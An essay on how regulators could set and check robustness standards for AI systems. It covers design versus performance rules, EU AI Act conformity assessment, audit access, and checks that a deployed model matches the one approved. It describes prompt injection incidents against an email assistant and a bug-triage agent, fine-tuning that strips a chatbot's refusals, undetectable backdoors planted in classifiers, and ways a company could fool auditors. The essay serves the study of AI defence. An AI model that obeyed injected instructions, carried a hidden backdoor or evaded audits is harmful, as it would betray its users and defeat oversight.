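Cryptography shows how a design standard can keep up with technology. NIST revised its publications to move its lists of approved cryptographic methods online, where it can edit them. It added new digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024 and a cipher family for small devices in September 2025. Since January 2024, an old cipher called Triple-DES has been approved only for reading or checking existing data. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) builds on an international standard, but Calis explains in *CMVP Approved Security Functions* that the programme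 may replace that standard's list of methods entirely. A regulator could adopt an international test method for robustness in the same way and maintain its own attack budgets and pass marks.

Validation is slower than editing a list. In June 2022 NIST reported a "significant backlog". According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, a review begins only after the laboratory has paid a fee and staff are available. Companies that retrain their models every few months could not wait in such a queue.

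### Crash tests and aircraft software

Vehicle crash tests are the best-known performance standard. Under US safety standard 208, a car with belted dummies hits a rigid wall at up to 35 miles per hour. For a dummy the size of an average man, the head-injury score may not exceed 700, and the chest may not be compressed by more than 63 millimetres. The manufacturer decides how to design the car's structure to meet these limits.

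The crash test works because injury research links the dummy's readings to injuries in people. Robust accuracy is linked much more weakly to harm on the road. An attacker also looks for whatever the manufacturer left unprotected, whereas the wall in a crash test does not change in response to the car.

Even with a wall, manufacturers can design for the test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in 2012 that hits only the outer driver's-side edge of the car's front. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its best rating, and only one did equally well. The accuracy clause would invite the same behaviour if the test attacks were published and never changed. A regulator should keep some attacks secret and add new ones regularly.

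Aviation software follows a process standard called DO-178C, which requires more work when the consequences of failure are worse. Software whose failure could bring down an aircraft must meet 71 objectives, while software whose failure would have only minor effects must meet 26. For the critical software, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements and test every condition in every decision. This is expensive, but the few manufacturers can spread the cost over aircraft that fly for decades.

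This method doesn't fit neural networks well, because no particular weight exists to meet the requirement "recognise a runway". EASA's guidance on machine learning therefore proposed "learning assurance", which includes requirements on the training data, the training process and the stability of the finished model. Robustness research can supply some of the evidence that a model meets these requirements, including proofs for small networks. The testing clause could borrow the idea of graded effort, so that an email agent with access to bank accounts gets much harder tests than one that only sorts newsletters.

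### Where real attackers strike

A binding rule is easier to justify where attacks already cause harm. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. In their phishing study, described earlier, the vast majority of the pages that confused the detector looked unlike anything in its training data, and the attackers' tricks had been known for decades.

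The effort and money an attack takes are also hard to measure. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, so a rule that measures an attack's difficulty by queries alone would leave out most of their work. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. A regulator setting a minimum cost per successful attack would therefore have little data to use.

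Real products often have protections that a test of the model alone would miss. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, often with ordinary software, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. A rule that required testing only that model could force Facebook to spend money on the layer that attackers reach least often.

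Later work supports this view for other security products. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders attacking software that detects network intruders normally have neither the model's weights nor a way to query it, and that defences against calculated attacks add little protection for the resources they require. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks and points out that academics carried out some of them without malice. It is unclear who else would want to carry out those attacks, or the one in McAfee's tape experiment.

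The evidence is limited because, as Apruzzese and colleagues admit, attackers may calculate adversarial examples without anyone being able to prove it. When a company builds its product on a publicly available model, attackers also have access to that model's weights. Even a rare attack on a car could kill someone, which may justify a rule before the first such attack.

Prompt injection has a worse record. In June 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let a stranger extract a company's confidential data by sending an email, without anyone clicking a link or opening a file. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the coding assistant Cline that installed an extra program on users' computers. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times before the developers withdrew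 it. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, traced the theft of the publishing credentials to a prompt injection against an AI agent that sorted the project's bug reports.

The case for the action clause is therefore stronger than for a limit on pixel changes. Attackers have used hidden instructions to cause damage outside the laboratory, and a rule about permissions would address such attacks at a cost that companies can estimate.

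### Trade law and common specifications

Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". The architecture clause specifies a design. A government could defend it on the grounds that resistance to attack can't be measured directly, but that defence would be weak for image classifiers, whose resistance researchers routinely test.

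Article 2.2 also bars regulations that restrict trade more than their purpose requires. If only a few domestic companies knew how to build the prescribed network, foreign governments would have good grounds to complain. The accuracy clause would be easier to defend because it permits any network that passes. The action clause also prescribes a result, but companies would probably meet it with only a few system designs.

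The agreement covers goods, so it applies to a car and the camera inside it. An email agent that customers use online is more likely to count as a service, which comes under a separate agreement.

In the EU, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write detailed rules itself, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that doesn't meet the request. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable time. The cybersecurity standard is late, but the Commission would struggle to claim that none is coming while the standards bodies plan to publish one in January 2027.

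A common specification also couldn't make one architecture compulsory. Companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity, but others may use a different solution if they can justify that it is at least as good. The Parliament and the member states would therefore have to pass a new law to make an architecture compulsory. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it also has to repeal the overlapping specification.

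### Outdated rules, shared weaknesses and small developers

Critics can point out that a design rule would soon be out of date. Coglianese and Lazer warn that prescribing a technology can remove the incentive to look for a cheaper or better one. Defenders can reply that NIST updates its list of ciphers without asking Congress. But AES has been a federal standard since 2001, and no defence against adversarial examples has held up for nearly that long. Lawmakers could write the goal into law, let an agency update the budgets and pass marks, and accept any method that does at least as well as the recommended ones.

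Another objection is that an approved design would spread the same weakness to every system that used it. If every car used the same network, one sticker might fool them all. Shared designs have worked well in cryptography, where most of the world uses the same few ciphers and benefits from the attention experts give them. But each user of a cipher has a different secret key, so breaking into one account doesn't open the others, and networks that share a design have no such key.

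This danger exists even without a rule, because many companies already build on the same few language models. The accuracy clause wouldn't make it much worse, but the architecture clause could, unless the prescribed design came with a strong proof that covered the attacks people actually use.

The costs would be hardest on small companies. If a round of tests costs 100,000 euros, that is 10% of annual sales for a company that sells a million euros a year, compared with 0.001% for one that sells ten billion. Training a classifier against attacks can also multiply the computing bill by about ten. Public test sets and ready-made robust models would help lower these costs. The AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which national authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions and can supply equipment and data.

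When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can study them, anyone can retrain a copy to remove its defences, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. It would be unfair to make the developer responsible for every product later built on the model, so the duties should fall mainly on the company that sells the finished product.

A test with full knowledge of the weights would treat open and closed models alike, because testers would get the weights of both. A test that gave credit for secrecy would favour closed models for a protection that disappears when someone steals the weights. However, Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. A regulator could report the results of both kinds of test. The action clause is the easiest for users of open models to follow,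 because they can build the permission checks around a model without retraining it.

### Proposals for a legal framework

Proposals for mandatory architecture are rare, and the closest ones mainly aim to prevent people from losing control of AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that powerful AI should come with mathematical proofs that it meets its specification, and that hardware should run it only with such proofs. Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan far ahead. Both proposals would restrict how companies build AI, but neither identifies a network that resists attacks such as hidden instructions or stickers that fool image classifiers.

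Tamponi and colleagues propose a more practical, layered set of standards for the EU. General standards would set common terms and principles for all products. Standards for each field would list the changes a system is likely to face, their causes and suitable countermeasures. The list would depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

They compare two medical products to show why this detail is necessary. Both use convolutional networks to find disease in images. The first detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and researchers tested it against six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The second detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The main worry there was a change in the patients, so researchers trained it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A single robustness test for medical imaging would have missed the main risk in one of the products.

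The last layer is a public collection of recommended methods and tests, maintained by the European standards bodies. Companies could propose new methods and report problems with old ones. These contributions would be advisory until the next official update but would help the standards bodies see which parts had become outdated. Tamponi and colleagues note that some benchmarks become obsolete within months, much faster than a committee can revise a standard.

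In this scheme, the draft testing clause could go into the general standard, because every provider can look for weaknesses. The accuracy clause could go into standards for particular fields, with a patch budget for road signs and a different one for medical scans. The action clause could go into a standard for agents. Constrained layers and other promising architectures would belong in the collection of recommended methods, which companies could use but would not have to.

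The main difficulty is the amount of work. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* calls the European committee the largest and most inclusive structure anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. The committee is still late in delivering a small set of general standards, and separate standards for every field could take many more years. The companies with the most staff to spare would also have the most influence over the recommended tests. The standards bodies could start with agents that can send data or spend money, since attackers are already exploiting them, and add other fields as evidence of harm appears.

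## How could a regulator check compliance?

A regulator with access to the company's files can confirm a network's structure and measure how well it withstands known attacks, but no test can establish that the network will withstand attacks nobody has tried yet. A regulator would also find it hard to tell from outside whether the company's servers run the network that the assessors tested.

If a manufacturer declares that no layer in its road-sign classifier amplifies a change to its input, an assessor has to confirm that the classifier has such layers, that they give it the promised resistance, and that the cars on the road run this classifier. Passing two of these checks isn't enough. The rescaled network described earlier could pass the first and third, yet it is as easy to fool as it was before rescaling.

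### Reading the structure from the files

An engineer who has a layer's weights W can check that the layer is orthogonal by multiplying Wᵀ by W and confirming that the result is the identity matrix. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have weights with the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each column has length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and the dot product of the columns is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. So WᵀW is the identity matrix, and the layer preserves every distance. If someone changed the first 0.6 to 0.9, the first column would have length 1.2, and the layer could stretch a change in its input by at least 20 percent.

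A weight file contains only tables of numbers, and the code that runs the network determines how the layers connect. Many networks add a layer's input to its output, an arrangement called a residual connection. Even if the layer never amplifies a change in its input, the sum can double that change. An inspector who checked only the tables would pass such a network, so the inspection has to include the source code.

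In an email agent, the part to inspect is ordinary software. If the company claims that every outgoing message goes through its permission checks, an inspector can test this by revoking the mail password that the checking program uses and then asking the agent to send a message. If the message still goes out, the agent has a way to send mail that bypasses the checks.

Query tests can't replace this kind of inspection. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, points out that these tests work the same way whatever is inside the model. That helps an assessor compare products, but checking compliance with a rule about layers requires examining the model's internals.

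### Published defences that later failed

Inventors of defences have often tested their own work and published high scores that other researchers soon overturned. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye and colleagues, examined nine defences from a leading conference that year whose inventors claimed, without mathematical proof, that they would withstand an attacker who has the model's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which make it hard to calculate which change to an input would increase the model's error but do not eliminate the harmful changes. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

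In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 defences they examined, although the inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 as teaching examples, so the result doesn't mean that every defence fails. But a regulator should treat an inventor's own test as weak evidence, even when the inventor is honest and knows about past mistakes.

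Evaluators responded with fixed attack suites such as AutoAttack, public leaderboards and attacks tailored to each defence. They also compiled five warning signs that a defence merely hides its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers now treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. The list doesn't cover every case, so a company could go through it honestly, find none of the signs and still have a weak defence.

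Attack suites can miss weaknesses too. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. He also cites evidence that TRADES, the adjustable training method described earlier, hides its gradients at some settings. Another type of defence, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification, looked strong until testers calculated its gradients correctly.

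The statistical error in a robustness score is small compared with the error from testing with weak attacks. On 10,000 test pictures, a score of 73.71 percent has a margin of about 0.9 percentage points either way at 95 percent confidence, whereas a stronger attack has often lowered a published score by more than 10 points. A regulator should therefore record which attacks a product withstood and when. Approval could lapse after a fixed time, or as soon as a new attack pushes the score below the legal minimum.

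### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose a laboratory sends 3,000 randomly chosen inputs to a product and sees no failure. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

A product with a failure rate of 0.1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A product with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. If a laboratory sees no failures in 3,000 trials, it can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most about 0.1 percent. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent.

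A limit of 0.1 percent is reassuring for a product that people use a few times a week, but less so when an attacker with a script can make 10,000 attempts, about ten of which would succeed at that rate. To lower the limit to one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million trials without a failure, which would take 35 days at one second each.

The calculation also assumes that failures in use arise in the same way as in the test, but attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose a filter lets through any request containing one particular string of eight letters, so that an attacker who knows the string succeeds every time. There are about 209 billion eight-letter strings, so if the laboratory puts a random one in each of its 3,000 trials, its chance of finding the right one is about one in 70 million.

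Expert testers find more weaknesses because they search for them deliberately, but a failure to find any can't be converted into a percentage. A useful report would state how many people attacked the product, for how many days, with what access and how many queries. A buyer could then see if, for example, the only testing was an afternoon's work by two people without access to the model's weights.

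### What auditors learn from queries and from weights

The auditor's access affects which weaknesses a test can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Checks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Fixed test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on another model |
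| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible output | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, internal signals, gradients and permission to retrain | Attacks calculated from gradients, study of internal signals, retraining to expose hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Review of training methods and data, tests aimed at known weak points |

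The auditor can combine these, and full white-box access includes everything in the two rows above it. In their view, an auditor limited to queries has to guess which inputs might cause trouble, because there are far too many to try. Such an auditor also can't tell whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request because of the model's training or because of a filter that the next customer could switch off. And a company that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

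In the simple test of Meta-SecAlign described earlier, an assessor with only the fixed attacks would have reported one failure in 200 attempts, while an assessor with the weights would have reported almost one in two.

Companies have reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's weights, since a leaked copy would hurt them commercially and help attackers. In 2021, while lobbying the EU on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They suggest that auditors could run any program on the model without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. They also think that legal rules already used for audits in other industries could help protect companies' secrets.

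Unlike documents, queries give evidence about the system itself, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore argues that auditors should always have at least query access. An assessor with the weights but no access to the finished product could miss a badly configured filter. A sound audit of a language-model product would therefore use the weights to attack the model and queries to attack the finished product.

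The EU AI Act makes access to a model's weights a last resort. Under Annex VII, notified bodies, which are independent organisations that governments authorise to check products, may examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after exhausting all other reasonable means and finding them insufficient. An assessor could cite results like those for Meta-SecAlign to argue that queries are insufficient for checking any claim about resistance to attack.

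### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Access to the weights doesn't reveal everything either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on sample applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has hidden a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants.

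A firm can build such a backdoor with digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The firm adds to the network a component that reads some of the input's least significant digits as a signature. The classifier reverses its normal answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly as before.

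A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a digital signature to find an input on which the altered network and the original disagree. If forging is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient tester can do this, where "efficient" means that the test's running time grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger. Even a tester who obtains some backdoored inputs can't use them to make a new one. The firm can alter any classifier this way without the training data.

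An inspector with the weights might notice the extra component. But for two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues designed backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. Both kinds of model include random numbers. The dishonest firm follows the prescribed training procedure, except that it draws these numbers in a way that conceals a pattern. To tell them from ordinary random numbers, an inspector would have to solve a problem that researchers believe is intractable. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for the other, a network with a single hidden layer, assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a large random network of connections. Neither proof covers the deep networks that companies usually sell.

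The result also limits tests of robustness. Suppose a training method always produces a perfectly robust classifier. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that classifier, every input to the backdoored version has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

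The obstacle is smaller for networks with certificates of the kind described earlier. If a valid proof shows that no change shorter than 0.14 alters a picture's label, then no backdoor can alter that label with a change that short. An assessor who requires such a proof doesn't have to find the backdoor, because the pictures it affects in this way won't get a certificate. Backdoors that need larger changes remain possible.

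Other remedies don't require detecting the backdoor, but each has a drawback. The assessor could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the training ran as prescribed, but this needs a standardised training procedure and takes considerably more computation than training alone. The buyer could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive that. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, works only if the buyer knows how large the changes that trigger the backdoor can be and the firm hasn't prepared for the noise.

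*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to remove some backdoors without detecting them, provided that the correct labels follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern. It is unclear whether labels for road signs or tumours meet that condition. For most networks, a regulator would have to rely on knowing who trained the model and whether to trust them.

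### Matching the running model to the tested one

Approval covers the model that the assessors tested, and a small change can undo its defences. One such change is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a limited set of examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chatbot model, followed nearly any harmful instruction after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened its refusals, though less.

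Customers may not notice when a supplier replaces the model behind an online service. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223 mentioned earlier, requires operators to tell users before updating a model. It recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

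ETSI also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so hashing it at one gigabyte per second takes less than two and a half minutes.

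If two hashes match, the files are identical. An assessor can't tell from a mismatch whether the change matters, because the hash changes both when a developer rounds the weights to save memory and when it trains away the model's refusals. The hash should also cover the filters, the developer's standing instructions and the permission settings, because a company could otherwise weaken the product without changing the weights.

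An inspector can buy a car and, with the maker's help, read the model file from its computer. An inspector can't reach the servers behind a chatbot in the same way, so a company could show the inspector one file and run another. Outsiders can still compare the chatbot's answers with those of the approved model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights and found that 11 gave a measurably different range of answers. Some suppliers may only have rounded the weights, so a difference doesn't prove deceit. A dishonest company could also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the approved model, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests.

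Secure hardware gives stronger evidence. Some processors can calculate a hash of the software they have loaded and sign it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If that software also checks the hash of the model, an auditor can verify both remotely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that the protected mode of the H100, a chip for large AI models, slowed most language-model requests by less than 7 percent.

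But the company under inspection may own the machine and could tamper with it. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from protected servers with equipment costing under 1,000 dollars. The attack requires physical access, which the owner has but an outside hacker rarely does. ETSI has since released TS 104 033, which sets security requirements for computing platforms used to train and run models, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026). A regulator could also require companies to keep the protected servers in a data centre that an independent firm controls.

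With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust the chip. The company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove mathematically that the committed weights produced a certain answer from a certain input. Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took under 15 minutes and produced a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. Newer methods may be faster, but many commercial models are much larger. At 15 minutes per answer, a service that gives a million answers a day would need more than 10,000 machines running around the clock to produce the proofs.

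Spot checks would make this practical. Suppose the company records all its answers in a form it can't change later, and the regulator then picks 300 at random and demands proofs. If another model produced 1 percent of the answers, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The 300 proofs would take one machine about three days. Random sampling works because the company has to record its answers before it knows which ones the regulator will pick.

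### Audit schemes, tools and assessors

Assessors also need an agreed procedure. ETSI's planned specification TS 104 216 is meant to help them judge whether a company meets EN 304 223. In January 2026 it was still in development, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. An assessor could check many provisions of EN 304 223 from records, such as the inventory of assets or the trail of changes to a model. The duty to withstand adversarial attacks is harder to check because EN 304 223 sets no attack budget or pass mark. Unless TS 104 216 supplies them, each assessor will have to choose them. EN 304 223 also recommends independent testers but does not require them.

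When ETSI launched another specification, TS 104 008, in January 2026, it argued that one-off audits no longer suffice for systems that keep changing (ETSI, 2026). ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) replaces the one-off audit with automated measurements throughout a product's life. The company may assess itself, bring in an outside auditor or seek certification. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) explains that the company turns its legal duties into metrics with thresholds. A new round of measurements then starts on a fixed schedule, after a model update or when performance drops.

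Each update to the hiring software could trigger a rerun of several thousand known attacks. This would show whether the update had broken an old defence, but it probably wouldn't reveal a weakness to a new kind of attack. The two worked examples in TS 104 008 are a support assistant that might leak personal data and a sales forecast whose input data gradually change. An assessor of robustness would have to develop the attack tests separately.

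In October 2026, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues published a more specific proposal for robustness, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They screened 2,890 publications and derived 43 requirements for audit schemes from the 74 they kept. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement, and 81.2 percent of the ratings were in agreement. They added a 44th requirement, on outside components and suppliers, in response to the practitioners' comments.

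In such an audit, the assessor judges a claim as specific as the accuracy clause for road signs, which sets a patch budget and a pass mark. The assessor must also decide whether the evidence is sufficient and when it is out of date. The ratings measure how sensible practitioners find the requirements, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

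Software can automate part of the testing. AUTO-ART, Talluri's open-source tool, includes more than 50 attacks and links its results to the AI Act and NIST's guidance. It begins with a screening that is about 30 times faster than a standard attack. He reports a rank correlation of at least 0.81 between the screening and AutoAttack, meaning they rank about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. The screening is therefore good enough to decide which models to test first, but too imprecise for a legal pass mark. Talluri evaluated his own tool, and the research behind the screening used only convolutional networks. Meyers offers a similar measure for rejecting vulnerable architectures early, and software that lets others repeat a test exactly.

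Language models may eventually do some of the experts' work. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent broke 75 percent of the defences in simplified exercises, but only 13 percent of those in researchers' real code. Another model broke 54 and 21 percent, respectively. Models have improved since then, so a regulator would need new figures before relying on the models.

The supply of qualified assessors is uncertain. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, mention the gradual designation of notified bodies as one source of uncertainty for companies. They also translate the Act's requirements into practical checks. Their only check for robustness to attacks is whether the company carries out adversarial testing, and they apply it to the company's processes and the final product, not to the model. An assessor who did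 only this could confirm that testing had taken place without learning whether the product withstood it.

The AI Act lets providers check their own compliance for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including hiring, so many products will never reach an outside assessor. Medical devices go through the procedure in medical device law, which involves a notified body for riskier devices. Spain's AESIA has a guide to conformity assessment for the period until the harmonised standards arrive. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but an authority must first discover the breach.

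### Claims that assessors can check now

The percentages in the table are examples.

| Claim | Who can check it | Access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer amplifies a change | An engineer | Weights and source code | Such layers alone don't ensure useful resistance |
| At least 60 percent of test pictures have a certificate | A laboratory with suitable software | Weights and source code | Certificates cover only small changes, and certifiers can contain errors |
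| At least 70 percent of test pictures keep their correct label under named attacks | A laboratory | Weights and source code | A better attack may lower the score |
| Outside text can't add an action to the agent's plan | A software security auditor | Source code, permission settings and a test account | Software faults or leaks between agents can defeat the design |
| The model has no backdoor | Nobody can confirm this in general | Even the weights may not be enough | The buyer has to trust whoever trained the model |
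| This file is the approved model | Anyone who has the file | The file and the published hash | Other parts of the product may have changed |
| The servers run the approved model | A specialist auditor | Signed hardware reports, or proofs for a sample of answers | The owner may tamper with the hardware, and proofs for large models are expensive |

Most of these checks require the weights or the source code. A manufacturer that trained its own road-sign classifier can hand over both. A vendor that builds hiring software on another company's language model often has neither the model's weights nor its source code, so its assessor can inspect the permissions and filters but depends on the supplier for the rest. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply, but it doesn't specify that this access must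 include the weights.
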